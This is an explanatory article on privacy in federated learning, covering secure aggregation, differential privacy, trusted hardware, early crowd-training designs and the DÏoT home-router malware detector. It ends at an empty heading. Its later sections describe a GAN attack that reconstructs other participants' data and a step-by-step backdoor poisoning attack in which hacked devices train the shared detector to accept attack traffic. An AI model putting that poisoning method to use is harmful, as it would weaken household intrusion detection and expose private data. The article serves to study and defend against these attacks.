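# Privacy-preserving crowdsourced training of machine-learning models, and whether local data stay private

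## How many devices train one model, and what can leak

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across many data holders. Each holder computes on its own data and sends only the results to a server, which combines them. Researchers at Google introduced the method around 2016 for use on phones. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists Google, Apple and Meta among the companies that run it in production. Others have applied it in hospitals, banks and household devices. One common use is detecting intrusions, malware, phishing or fraud. The method is appealing because the raw data never leave their holders. Whether the data also stay private depends on what the results contain, who can read them and which protections the builders added.

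### Models, parameters and gradients

A model is the result of training on data, and people use it to make predictions or generate something new. This is roughly the definition in *The UK-US Blog Series on Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2023), by CDEI, a British government centre for data ethics, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the models that phones train together can have millions of them. A detection model predicts a label, such as harmful or harmless, or normal or abnormal.

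A toy spam filter with one parameter, w, shows how training works. It scores a message by multiplying the number of links by w. A score near 1 means spam and a score near 0 means harmless. At w = 0.5, a message with two links scores 1. The user has marked it harmless, so the right score is 0 and the squared error is 1. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how to change each parameter to reduce the error on given data. Here it has one entry, 2 × links × (score − right score) = 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. The entry is positive, which means a larger w would increase the error, so training lowers w by a small fraction of the gradient, say 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. At w = 0.3, the message scores 0.6 and the squared error falls to 0.36. Real training adjusts every parameter at once, repeatedly, over many examples.

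That 4 depends on both the number of links and the user's own label. Anyone who holds a gradient therefore holds something computed from private data, and this causes every privacy problem with updates.

### Why detection gains from many contributors

A detection model needs examples of what it should catch, and any one person has few of them. Google PAIR's interactive explainer *How Federated Learning Protects Privacy* (2022) uses the example of a new scam about car warranties. If Alice's phone trains only on her messages, the scam will get through until she has marked several copies as spam, even though Bob has already marked the same text on his phone. Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026) explain in *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* that one participant's records are typically too few to represent the distribution they come from, so a model fitted to them alone has a large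 error. Collaboration helps to the extent that the participants' data resemble one another.

Banks have plenty of records, but each bank may see only part of a money-laundering scheme. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes launderers who route funds through several institutions so that each bank's part of the chain looks legitimate. It cites an estimate that $800 billion to $2 trillion is laundered worldwide each year. A jointly trained model can pass what one bank has found to the others, though averaging parameters does not by itself link the transactions in a chain.

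Copying all the records onto one server would solve the shortage, but they are highly sensitive. A phishing detector trains on the pages people visited, an intrusion detector on their home network traffic, and a fraud detector on their payments. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), which named federated learning, lists passwords, web addresses and messages among the data a keyboard model would have to train on. A central store can leak, its owner can misuse it, and privacy law may forbid it. According to CDEI, many organisations decide against sharing data, which prevents them from building the joint fraud detector.

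### One training round

McMahan and colleagues also set out the standard procedure, federated averaging, and many systems still run some variant of it. It goes in rounds.

1. The server picks a random subset of the available clients and sends each of them the current model. Phones usually qualify only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Zhao and colleagues give hundreds to thousands of phones per round as typical, against five to ten clients when the clients are institutions.
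2. Each chosen client trains that model on its own records with gradient steps like the one above, often going through its data several times.
3. The client sends back its new parameters, or the difference between the new ones and the old ones. That difference is its update. The server also needs to know how many records the client used.
4. The server averages what came back. The result is the model for the next round.

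The average gives clients with more records more say:

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the parameter value that client k ended up with, nₖ is its number of records, and n is the number of records across all the clients in the round. Suppose one client has 100 records and ends training at 0.2, and another has 300 records and ends at 0.6. Their weights are 100/400 and 300/400, so the new value is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5. A plain average would have given 0.4. The weighted sum also works on updates. If both clients started the round at 0.4, they send −0.2 and +0.2, the weighted total is +0.1, and the parameter again moves to 0.5.

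When every client takes a single gradient step over all its data, this rule gives the same result as one step on the pooled records. With many local steps this no longer holds, and McMahan and colleagues had to rely on experiments. They trained two models to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and averaged the parameters. The averaged model was bad when the two had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a lower error on the full training set than either original model. Each round of federated averaging likewise begins with one shared model. In their experiments, the extra local work cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

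In 2024 Daly and colleagues put the practical size limit for models trained on phones at about 10 to 20 million parameters, because of network and device constraints. A model that size suits a keyboard or a small detector but is far smaller than a large language model.

### Who could read private data

The basic method provides only data locality, meaning that raw records stay on the client. McMahan and colleagues argued that this is worth having because an update cannot contain more information than the records behind it, generally contains much less, and can be discarded after averaging. They conceded in a footnote that an update can still contain a lot. If a model has separate parameters for each word, the gradient is zero for every word a user never typed, so the non-zero entries reveal the words she did type. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for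 Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, noted that common neural networks for predicting the next word have the same weakness. Researchers have since rebuilt whole training records from updates, as CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) recounts. The standard survey of the field, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019), states that the basic method has no formal privacy guarantee.

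Ordinary encryption in transit deals with eavesdroppers on the network. That leaves the parties who have a legitimate place in the system, and they see quite different things:

- **The honest-but-curious server.** Its operators follow the protocol and change nothing, but they may keep and study every update that arrives. Daly and colleagues describe an attacker who can store and analyse what the server receives but cannot write and deploy new code there. A prying employee with access to the logs would fit.
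- **The malicious server.** Its operators depart from the protocol, for example by sending clients an altered model that makes their updates give more away. Zhao and colleagues regard the server as the source of the strongest privacy threats, since it both distributes the model and collects the updates.
- **Another client.** A participant receives the current model in every round it joins and can compare successive versions to see what changed. Other clients' individual updates do not reach it. It can, however, send manipulated updates of its own to draw out information about the others' data.
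- **Whoever receives the finished model.** For a phone feature this can mean hundreds of millions of devices. Some recipients can only feed the model inputs and watch the outputs, while someone with full control of a device can read every parameter. The engineers who ordered the training belong here too, and they may hold versions from several runs.

Some defences protect the updates during training, which CDEI calls "input privacy". Others limit what the trained model reveals, which it calls "output privacy". A system can have strong protection of one kind and none of the other.

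### Secure aggregation

The server can apply the averaging rule using just the total of the clients' contributions. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that uses this fact to give the server only the sum of many updates.

The core of it is arithmetic. Three phones hold the values 4, 7 and 1. Each pair of phones shares a random number, a mask, that the server does not have. One phone of the pair adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. Let the mask be 5 for phones A and B, −2 for A and C, and 9 for B and C:

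| Phone | Private value | Masks | Number it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 5, + (−2) | 7 |
| B | 7 | − 5, + 9 | 11 |
| C | 1 | − (−2), − 9 | −6 |

The server adds 7, 11 and −6 and gets 12, which is also 4 + 7 + 1, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. With masks this small, the numbers sent would still give clues about the values. The actual protocol therefore uses arithmetic that wraps round to zero at a fixed number, like a clock, and the phones pick their masks uniformly at random from the whole range. If the numbers wrap at 16, phone C sends 10 instead of −6, and the total of 28 becomes 12. Each masked number is then equally likely to be any number in the range, whatever the value underneath.

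Phones can drop out, though. If C loses its connection after the others have applied their masks, the server holds 7 and 11, which add up to 18, but the true total for A and B is 11. The extra 7 is the sum of the masks −2 and 9, which C's mask would have cancelled. Bonawitz and colleagues had each phone split its mask secrets into shares beforehand and send them, encrypted, to the other phones. If enough phones stay connected, the server can use their shares to rebuild the missing phone's masks and subtract them.

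This repair creates a new weakness because the server could treat C as missing when its number was only late, collect the shares, and remove the masks from C's value. So each phone also adds a second mask and gives the other phones only shares of it. For each phone, the others release shares of either the pairwise masks or the second mask, never both. Against an honest-but-curious server, rebuilding a secret should require shares from more than half of the phones. The threshold rises to two thirds if the operators may lie about who dropped out, and to four fifths if they can also read the memory of some phones. With about a thousand phones and a million parameters, each phone transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without this protection.

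Secure aggregation thus protects against an honest-but-curious server, but much less against a malicious one. Phones can't communicate directly, so the server relays their keys and could substitute its own. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged this gap and judged it tolerable. A simpler attack uses fake participants. If the server's operators secretly run phones B and C, they can subtract 7 and 1 from the total of 12 to get A's 4. In 2024, Daly and colleagues still called a scalable defence against such injected messages an open problem.

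The protocol also does not protect against other clients or recipients of the finished model, because the exact sum goes into the model they all receive. Because the server cannot look at individual updates, it has a harder time noticing a participant who sends false ones.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can work out from the output. It caps how much one person's or record's data can change the probability of any result, and it does so by adding noise. Formally, a randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's (or one record's) data,

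Pr(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

In federated learning, A is the whole training procedure, including its random choices, and S could be all the models that flag a particular message as spam. ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε is stricter. δ (delta) is a tiny additional allowance.

At ε = 1 the factor e^ε is 2.72. Suppose training without Alice's data would produce a certain kind of model with probability 10%. Then, leaving δ aside, training with her data produces it with a probability between 3.7% and 27%, because the inequality holds in both directions. Somebody who sees that kind of model learns a little about whether Alice took part, and no further analysis of the model can strengthen the evidence beyond a factor of 2.72. The factor is 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

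That last figure fits poorly with common practice. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a widely used guide, rates ε up to 1 as strong protection, up to 10 as reasonable, and above 10 as weak or no formal protection. The middle grade is based more on custom than on mathematics, and the guide describes it as an undocumented but widely used goal. For ε above 10, the guide calls for other evidence, such as simulated attacks on the model, before the model is released. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data, keeps the same three grades.

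The protection a stated ε provides also depends on how many releases it covers and on the unit of protection. According to training slides from NIST, a release at ε₁ and another at ε₂ have a combined ε of ε₁ + ε₂. Training sends out a new model every round, so an accurate ε has to cover all the rounds. The unit of protection is what the guarantee hides, which may be one record or everything one person contributed. For a bank customer with 300 payments, a record-level guarantee hides any single payment but may leave the customer's general habits visible. Kairouz and colleagues recommend no single ε, but they call the person-level guarantee stronger because one person usually contributes many records.

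Training adds the noise after clipping, which scales down any update above a fixed size so that no participant can move the total by more than that size. With a cap of 5, the phones' values 4, 7 and 1 become 4, 5 and 1, and the total drops from 12 to 10. Noise with a typical size of 25 would be larger than that total, but across 10,000 phones it shifts the average by only about 0.0025. Training across a large crowd therefore loses far less accuracy to this protection than training across a handful of institutions, at least when the guarantee is meant to hide a whole client.

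Gary Howarth of NIST, who helped write its 2025 guidelines for judging differential privacy claims, points out that small groups stand out in data and may need more noise to protect them. Attacks are rare in most people's data, so the added noise may make a detector less accurate on the cases it is meant to catch.

Who adds the noise determines which observers it protects against. In the central version, the server adds noise to the sum, so other clients and recipients of the finished model get only noisy versions. The server still receives the exact figures, and everyone else has to trust its operators to add the noise. In the local version, each client adds noise before sending anything, which protects the data even from a malicious server. This reduces accuracy so much that training needs a very large number of clients. Kairouz and colleagues mention a spam classifier at Snap that used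 up to a billion reports.

Distributed differential privacy is a compromise in which each client adds a little noise before secure aggregation, so that the server receives a sum with enough noise. It depends on the aggregation being sound, so a malicious server is again a problem. When Daly and colleagues reviewed the field, it was still less accurate than central differential privacy.

### Trusted execution environments

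A trusted execution environment (TEE) is processor hardware that isolates a program from the operator of the machine it runs on. The operator cannot read the program's working memory or interfere with its execution, except through the inputs the program accepts. The hardware can also prove to a remote party which program is running and in what state it started, which is called attestation.

In federated learning, a phone checks the attestation before sending anything, then encrypts its update so that only the attested program can open it. The operators store and pass along data they cannot read. Inside the TEE, the program sums the updates, adds the noise and releases only the noisy result. If the operators swap in a different program, the attestation changes and the phones can refuse to send their updates.

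A TEE can therefore protect updates from a malicious server as well as from an honest-but-curious one. It also removes the need to trust the server under central differential privacy, because outsiders can check that the program adds the noise. Fake participants are still dangerous if the program releases a plain sum, but they are much less useful to an attacker if it adds enough noise to hide one person.

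A TEE does not protect output privacy by itself, because a model trained in one without noise can reveal as much to its recipients as any other. Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is harmless. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to the exact binary the hardware reports, which in practice requires published code and a reproducible build. Side channels, such as running time and memory access patterns, can also leak data to an operator who watches the machine from outside. Kairouz and colleagues considered it difficult to exclude them all, and Daly and colleagues warned that such a leak, or a bug in the hardware's protections, could expose private data even when the rest of the system works correctly.

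For that reason Kairouz and colleagues wanted systems to degrade gracefully. If a TEE's hardware fails, the attacker gets whatever clients sent to it, whether model updates or raw training examples. In 2019 Kairouz and colleagues strongly advised against sending raw examples. Google's newer keyboard system, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), nevertheless uploads encrypted raw data.

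## Two early designs for learning from a crowd

Before federated averaging appeared in 2016, two research groups had designed ways to train one model across many people's devices. Both designs kept the raw data on the device and added noise to what the device sent. The noise limited what anyone could learn about a single record. In 2017 an attack on one of the designs started an argument over whether protecting single records was the right goal.

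### Crowd-ML

Hamm, Champion and colleagues (2015), in *Crowd-ML*, described a system in which phones learn from their own sensor readings, for example to recognise whether the owner is walking or driving. A server keeps the model's parameters, and each phone works to its own schedule:

1. The phone collects labelled records until it has a batch of b.
2. It downloads the current parameters.
3. It computes a gradient for each record and averages the b gradients.
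4. It adds random noise to every number in the average and uploads the result, along with the batch size and noisy counts of its errors and labels.
5. The server moves the parameters a small step against the noisy gradient.

Training does not proceed in rounds. A phone that loses its connection keeps collecting data and tries again later. The phone adds the noise itself, so this is local differential privacy.

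How much noise the phone needs depends on how far one record can move the averaged gradient. Hamm and colleagues worked this out for logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each class a probability. The phone first scales a record's features so that their absolute values add up to at most 1. The record's gradient is then those features multiplied by the model's errors, one per class. If the model gives the correct class probability P, it is off by 1 − P there, and its errors on all the other classes add up to another 1 − P. The errors therefore total at most 2, and so do the absolute values in the gradient. Swapping one record for another takes away at most 2 and adds at most 2, so the sum over the batch changes by at most 4 and the average by at most 4/b. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell curve, and its average size is

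noise = 4 / (b × ε)

At ε = 10, the noise scale is 0.4 for a batch of 1 and 0.02 for a batch of 20. In the digit-reading experiment below, the gradient had 500 numbers (50 features for each of 10 classes), so one record's share averaged at most 0.004 per number. Even with batches of 20, the noise was at least five times that size. The server learns almost nothing from a single upload, and training works only because the noise averages out over thousands of them. Larger batches help because they reduce the noise faster than the number of uploads. Compared with a batch of 1, a batch of 20 means a twentieth as many uploads, but the variance of the noise in each is 400 times smaller.

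Students and staff carried seven Android phones for a few days to test the system. The phones learned to use motion-sensor data to distinguish standing still, walking and riding in a vehicle, with labels from Google's activity recognition service. The error levelled off after about 50 records, roughly seven per phone. Hamm and colleagues ran this test with the privacy noise switched off, so it showed that phones could learn together but not how much the noise would increase the error.

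They measured how the noise affected accuracy in simulations of 1,000 devices, each holding about 60 images of handwritten digits. Without noise, the shared model misclassified about 10% of the test digits, the same as a model trained on all the images in one place. Devices that trained alone misclassified about half. With noise at ε = 10, the error rose, and batches of 20 gave the lowest error. When devices sent noisy records instead of noisy gradients, a server that trained on them step by step got about 90% wrong, no better than guessing. Slow connections made little difference with batches of 20. A second experiment, on photographs of objects, gave similar results with higher errors.

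Both approaches were unusable at much smaller values of ε, so the system worked at about the loosest setting that *How to DP-fy ML* rates as reasonable. The proof also assumes that each record enters only one batch, but the simulations went through the data up to five times. For a record that enters five batches, adding up the ε values gives a total of 50.

### Sharing a fraction of the gradients

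Shokri and Shmatikov (2015), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, designed their system for institutions such as hospitals, which hold sensitive records they are not allowed to pool. It trains neural networks, which are far larger than Crowd-ML's classifier. Each participant downloads the latest parameters, makes one full training pass over its own data and calculates how much each parameter changed. It uploads only a fraction of those changes, either the largest ones or a random selection of those above a threshold. The server adds the changes it receives to the shared parameters.

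Shokri and Shmatikov reported the following accuracy on two standard image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of house numbers from street photographs. A participant training alone had 600 or 1,000 images.

| Images | All data pooled | 10% shared | 1% shared | 0.1% shared | Each alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.17% | 99.14% | 98.71% | 96.45% | 93.16% |
| House numbers | 92.99% | 93.12% | 89.86% | 74.81% | 81.82% |

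Sharing a tenth of the parameters barely reduced accuracy, because a few parameters account for most of the change in any one training pass. On the house-number data, sharing a thousandth gave worse results than training alone.

Shokri and Shmatikov saw that even a few gradients could leak information about a participant's data, so they added differential privacy. The participant limits each gradient to a narrow range, picks a parameter at random and compares a noisy version of its gradient with a noisy threshold. If it meets the threshold, the participant uploads a copy of the gradient with separate noise added. When enough participants shared enough of their gradients, the resulting models were still more accurate than models trained alone.

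The weak point is that they stated the privacy budget, ε, per uploaded parameter and for one pass over the data. Their digit-reading network had 105,506 parameters, so sharing 10% of them at ε = 1 each gives a total of about 10,550 for a single pass. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) put the total privacy loss per participant on the digits at more than several thousand, a limit too loose to guarantee anything in practice. Shmatikov later accepted the point in a paper he co-wrote, *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018). It describes the ε values the design needed as extremely large and the protection as correspondingly small. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (Phong, Aono and colleagues, 2017) also reported that an honest-but-curious server could learn local data under the design.

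### An attack by an ordinary participant

Shokri and Shmatikov assumed that participants would follow the protocol and at most study what they received. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) dropped that assumption in *Deep Models Under the GAN*. Their attacker is a normal participant who has no access to the server and wants to learn what another participant's data look like.

The attacker uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into images, the other network evaluates them, and the generator adjusts until its images pass. Hitaj and colleagues compare the generator to a police artist who has never seen the suspect and redraws the face until the witness agrees it matches.

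The attacker uses the shared model to learn what another participant's data look like. Suppose Alice's phone holds photos labelled "Alice". The attacker trains a generator to produce images that the current shared model also labels "Alice". He then labels those images "Eve", as if they showed somebody else, and trains on them, so the shared model starts to confuse the two. Alice's phone corrects this by sending updates that capture finer details of her face, and the updated model guides the generator more accurately in the next round.

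Hitaj and colleagues first tried this with two participants, a victim holding the digits 0 to 4 and an attacker holding 5 to 9. The generator produced recognisable copies of the victim's digits even when each side exchanged only 10% of the parameters. They then used 400 photos of 40 people. Forty honest participants each held one person's photos, and the attacker held no data. The attacker still obtained a good likeness of the target face with the noise of Shokri and Shmatikov's design switched on. Images came out sharper and sooner when the attacker used the false label than when he only watched.

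Secure aggregation would not help, because the attacker needs only the shared model. Hitaj and colleagues concluded that collaborative training was "fundamentally broken" and in one respect worse than a central database, where only the operator can abuse the data.

The attack succeeded at ε values of 10 and 100 per parameter, which offer almost no formal protection. At 0.01 it failed, but the model also learned nothing. The experiments therefore do not show that the attack defeats a strict record-level guarantee on a working model, a claim Hitaj and colleagues supported only by argument.

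### Why the guarantee did not cover it

Record-level differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one record can change the result of training. Removing one of Alice's ten photos changes the result very little, because the model can still learn her face from the other nine, so the guarantee can hold even though the model has learned her face. The attacker needed only a model that had learned Alice's face, not any particular photo, and a model that labels her photos correctly has learned it. Hitaj and colleagues said they had not broken differential privacy, but objected that the designers had applied it to the wrong unit.

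User-level protection limits how much a model trained with all of Alice's photos can differ from one trained with none of them. The model trained without her photos can't help anyone reconstruct her face, and a strict guarantee keeps the real model close to it.

A record-level guarantee implies a user-level one, but the user-level guarantee weakens with every record a person contributes. Swapping one record can multiply an output's probability by up to e^ε, so ten photos at ε = 1 give ε = 10 for the whole set. In Crowd-ML's simulations, 60 records at ε = 10 give ε = 600 for the device.

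### Typical images and stored images

Shmatikov responded to the attack the same year in his lecture *Privacy in the Year 2027* (2017), where he defined a breach as the difference between what a model reveals about a member of its training set and what it reveals about anyone else from the same population. Melis and colleagues developed the point. A GAN produces a typical member of a class, and because all handwritten nines look alike, a generated nine resembles nines outside the training set as well as those in it. When Melis and colleagues ran the attack on a model that classifies faces by gender, it produced a generic female face that did not reveal whose photos were in the training set. They also objected that the attack assumes one participant holds all the data for a class, and they knew of no real deployment like that. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) also states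 that there is no evidence of the attack producing actual training images.

This reply seems largely right for many detection models, because their classes are "harmful" and "harmless" and every participant contributes examples of both. A generator used against such a model would at best produce a typical phishing page, which is roughly what the model is meant to recognise.

The reply is weaker where a class belongs to one person or one institution. If the class is Alice, a typical member of it is a picture that shows what she looks like, even if it isn't one of the ten on her phone. Hitaj and colleagues also give the example of a participant whose records all come from cancer patients. The generated patients don't exist, but they all have cancer, which may be the fact the participant needed to keep private.

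Melis and colleagues also found leaks that did not depend on what is typical of a class. Their attacker, again a participant, compared successive versions of the shared model to infer facts unrelated to its task, such as whether a certain person appeared in the photos used to train a gender classifier. The attacker needed other photos of that person to train on. On text reviews, the attacker inferred the reviewers' region with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was still 0.84 when participants shared only 10% of their updates, as Shokri and Shmatikov had suggested. On photos, the attack weakened with more than about a dozen participants. A record-level guarantee does not rule out such inferences, because they concern a whole group of records.

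### Protecting the whole participant

Hitaj and colleagues expected user-level protection to stop their attack but did not know how to build it into a working system. Later in 2017, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues added this protection to federated averaging in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*. With enough users, their language models lost almost no accuracy, and the main drawback was extra computation.

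The method works much worse with small groups. Melis and colleagues tried it on a gender classifier with up to 30 participants, and the model never became usable. They estimated that the method needs at least thousands of participants. A phone maker can recruit that many, but most groups of hospitals or banks, the users Shokri and Shmatikov had in mind, cannot.

User-level protection has since become the standard advice. NIST's 2025 guidelines recommend it as the safest default and warn that protecting single events can be surprisingly weak, according to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the compliance firm Captain Compliance. The strength of user-level protection still depends on ε. Mjachky and Homoliak (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks Applied for Privacy Preservation in Biometric-Based Authentication and Identification*, mention one study that recovered data despite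 user-level noise.

### Recruited and paid crowds

Hamm and colleagues imagined volunteers who browse a web page of learning tasks and install an app. Some newer schemes recruit participants and pay them. *CrowdFL* (Feng, Helena and colleagues, 2022) presents a marketplace for federated learning on phones. Someone who wants a model posts a task, the kind of data needed, a starting model and a test set. Phone owners sign up, and the platform picks the best candidates by processor, memory, storage and reputation. The chosen phones train the model by federated averaging and earn points that their owners may exchange for money. Dropping out or uploading odd-looking parameters lowers a phone's reputation.

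Feng and colleagues tested it with four phones. On a diabetes dataset, the shared model reached 64.9% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for training on pooled data. Selecting clients by reputation kept out one with missing data values. Without that selection, accuracy fell from 65% to 58%.

For privacy, CrowdFL relies on keeping data on the phones. Feng and colleagues describe neither noise nor secure aggregation, and secure aggregation would interfere with the reputation scheme, since the platform has to see each phone's parameters to judge whether they are abnormal. Recruitment can also leak information before training starts, because a person who signs up for a task that requires diabetes records reveals that she probably has some.

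Another proposal lets participants have different levels of protection. In Crowd-ML, the administrator chose ε for everyone, with a small value for data such as location and a large one for room temperature. *Crowdsourcing in federated learning* (2025), an extended abstract from the University of Moratuwa in Sri Lanka, argues that uniform noise can hurt the model and ignores differences in people's privacy needs. It discusses the trade-off between individual protection and accuracy, and how to add noise with the least damage. A participant who chooses her own ε would need to know whether it covers one of her records or all of them. With 60 records, an ε of 1 for each can add up to an ε of 60 for everything she contributed.

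## Detecting hacked household devices, and what surveys of such systems found

Internet-connected cameras, plugs and light bulbs often ship with security holes that their makers fix late or never. The Mirai malware got into such devices through weaknesses like easily guessed default passwords, then used them to flood other computers with traffic. In *DÏoT*, Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues (2018) presented a system in which home routers jointly learn to spot infected devices. To their knowledge, it was the first use of federated learning for this kind of detection.

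### Reading traffic like a language

DÏoT uses anomaly detection, learning how a device normally communicates and raising an alarm when the device departs from that pattern. Conventional intrusion detectors look for signatures, the patterns of known attacks, and miss a new attack until the vendor publishes its signature. Anomaly detectors tend to raise many false alarms, especially when one model has to cover devices as different as a thermometer and a washing machine. DÏoT's designers therefore trained a separate model for each type of device. A smart plug, for example, does little more than switch on and off, so its normal traffic is easy to learn.

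The client is the home's gateway, the router that connects its devices to the internet. A service provider runs the server, and the designers suggest Microsoft, Amazon or Google for this role. When a new device joins the network, the gateway identifies its type from its traffic, which takes 30 minutes and is correct 98.2% of the time. A type covers similar products from one maker, such as two models of Edimax smart plug. The gateway downloads the model for that type, trains it on the device's traffic and sends the changes to the server, which combines them with other gateways' changes by federated averaging.

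Data cross a network in small units called packets. The gateway records seven features of each packet: its direction, the kind of port (a numbered channel) at each end, its length, its control flags, its protocols and the time since the previous packet. It does not use the packet's contents. Each distinct combination of features gets its own symbol, so traffic becomes a string of symbols. A neural network uses the last 20 symbols to estimate the probability of each possible next one, much as a phone keyboard predicts the next word.

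DÏoT counts a packet as anomalous if the model gave it a probability below 1%. Because normal traffic also contains some anomalous packets, the gateway checks 250 packets at a time and raises an alarm only when more than half of them are anomalous. Malware also lowers the probabilities the model gives to the harmless packets around it. In one recording from an Edimax plug, two malicious packets got probabilities below 1 in 10,000, and the harmless packet after them got less than 1 in a million because it had never followed such a sequence in the training data.

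### Tests with real malware

The designers bought 33 household devices of 23 types and recorded their traffic in a laboratory while pressing every button the devices offered. They also put 14 devices in people's homes for a week. Five of the 33 were vulnerable to Mirai, so the designers infected those and recorded about 22 million packets as the malware went through its stages.

| What the malware was doing | Share of 250-packet windows flagged | Average time to detection |
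|---|---|---|
| Preparing the device | 100% | 0.52 seconds |
| Installing itself | 93.45% | 0.27 seconds |
| Scanning for other victims | 100% | 0.17 seconds |
| Flooding a target | 88.96% | 0.09 seconds |
| Waiting for orders | 33.33% | 68 minutes |

The paper reports a detection rate of 95.6%, an average delay of 257 milliseconds and no false alarms during the week in people's homes. The detection rate is a simple average over the four active stages, and would be 83% with the waiting stage included. The early stages matter most to a household, and DÏoT performed strongly there. It recognised the preparation stage after 223 of its roughly 900 packets, so a gateway could cut the device off before the malware is installed.

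Some of the figures probably overstate performance slightly. The designers chose the alarm thresholds using the same attack recordings they used to measure the detection rate. The system raised no false alarms in one week, but the true rate could still be up to about three a week. Separate models clearly helped, though. A single model for all the devices caught slightly more attacks (97.21%) but flagged 0.67% of normal windows, or about eight false alarms a day for 14 devices.

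The designers simulated gateways training together by dividing the home recordings at random among up to 15 clients. The model detected 95.60% of attacks when trained with all the data in one place, and 95.43%, 95.01% and 94.07% when the same data were spread over 5, 9 and 15 clients, still without false alarms. When each client had very little data, going from 2 clients to 15 cut the false alarm rate by 21 percentage points, to zero. For the Edimax plugs, less than 25 hours of traffic was enough to end the false alarms, so ten homes could reach that total with about two and a half hours each. These results support pooling what the gateways learn, but random slices of the same recordings resemble one another far more than the traffic of 15 different families would.

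### What the server learns about a household

The raw traffic of household devices is revealing. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, warn that it can be used to profile people's behaviour and habits. A kettle's traffic shows when somebody is up and making tea, and a door sensor's shows when people come and go. In DÏoT this traffic stays on the gateway, but the design adds no noise and no secure aggregation, and the gateway sends the server more than one kind of message:

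- It asks for a model for each type of device in the home, which amounts to an inventory. The types have neutral labels such as "type#23", but anyone who buys a kettle and connects it can find out which label it gets. A list of homes with a particular insecure camera would be useful to a hacker.
- It reports how much data it trained on, because the averaging rule needs this number. The designers note that the amount depends on how long the device has been in the home and how much people use it. A run of such reports would show whether a device is in use or the house has gone quiet.
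- It sends its update. The network has one input for each symbol, so the parameters attached to a packet type that never occurred should stay unchanged. This is the weakness that McMahan and colleagues noticed in models with separate parameters for each word. Here it could show whether somebody had used a particular function of a device.
- It reports alarms. A manufacturer's software update can change the behaviour of thousands of devices overnight, so the server compares alarms across homes and cancels those that appear everywhere at once, if necessary after a human expert has checked. The operators therefore also learn which homes have an infected device.

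Secure aggregation could hide the updates and the data counts inside a sum, but not the requests or the alarms. The designers did not measure how much any of these messages reveals. *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, a survey of attacks and defences, describes how attackers recovered images from a single update, but neither DÏoT paper tested whether strings of packet symbols could be recovered the same way.

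### Poisoning by a hacked device

Some of the participants that help train a shared detector may be hacked devices it is meant to detect. They can poison the shared model by sending false data or updates that make it less accurate or unable to detect certain attacks. The most useful kind of poisoning for a hacker is a backdoor, which makes the model classify one chosen kind of attack as harmless while otherwise working normally.

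DÏoT's designers knew of the danger. They assumed that devices are clean when they leave the factory and that nobody has hacked the gateway. They also expected that a hacker would find it hard to disguise an attack as normal traffic, since changing the packets enough to fool the model would usually spoil the attack. In 2020 Nguyen and colleagues, three of whom had helped design DÏoT, published an attack that avoids this difficulty by changing what the model regards as normal. It requires control of some household devices but no gateway:

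1. The hacker takes over devices of one type in a number of homes, or connects devices of his own.
2. Each device goes on working normally and mixes in a small amount of attack traffic, preferably at busy moments.
3. The gateway sees too few odd packets in any window to raise an alarm, so it stores the mixture as normal training data.
4. The gateway trains on the mixture and honestly reports the result. Its update now contains a little of the backdoor.
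5. The server averages the updates and sends the new model to every home with that type of device, including homes where nothing is infected. In later rounds, the backdoor grows stronger.

The rule that protects households from false alarms also lets some attack traffic go undetected. In tests with five device types, attack traffic could reach an average of 37% of the volume of normal traffic before DÏoT detected it.

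Nguyen and colleagues then simulated 100 homes with a Netatmo weather station. When 20 of the homes had a hacked device and the attack traffic was 35% of the normal traffic, the shared model accepted all the attack traffic as harmless. It still classified all the normal traffic correctly, so nobody would have noticed the attack from the model's everyday performance. The attack succeeded completely unless 5% of the homes or fewer had a hacked device.

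Twenty per cent is a large share if millions of homes train one model, but DÏoT trains a separate model for each device type, and an unusual device may have only a few hundred owners in the system. A hacker who buys some of those devices can supply a good part of the training data. The separate models, which nearly eliminated false alarms, therefore make poisoning easier. They also weaken secure aggregation, because a sum over a few homes hides each home's contribution less well than a sum over thousands.

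### Hiding updates or inspecting them

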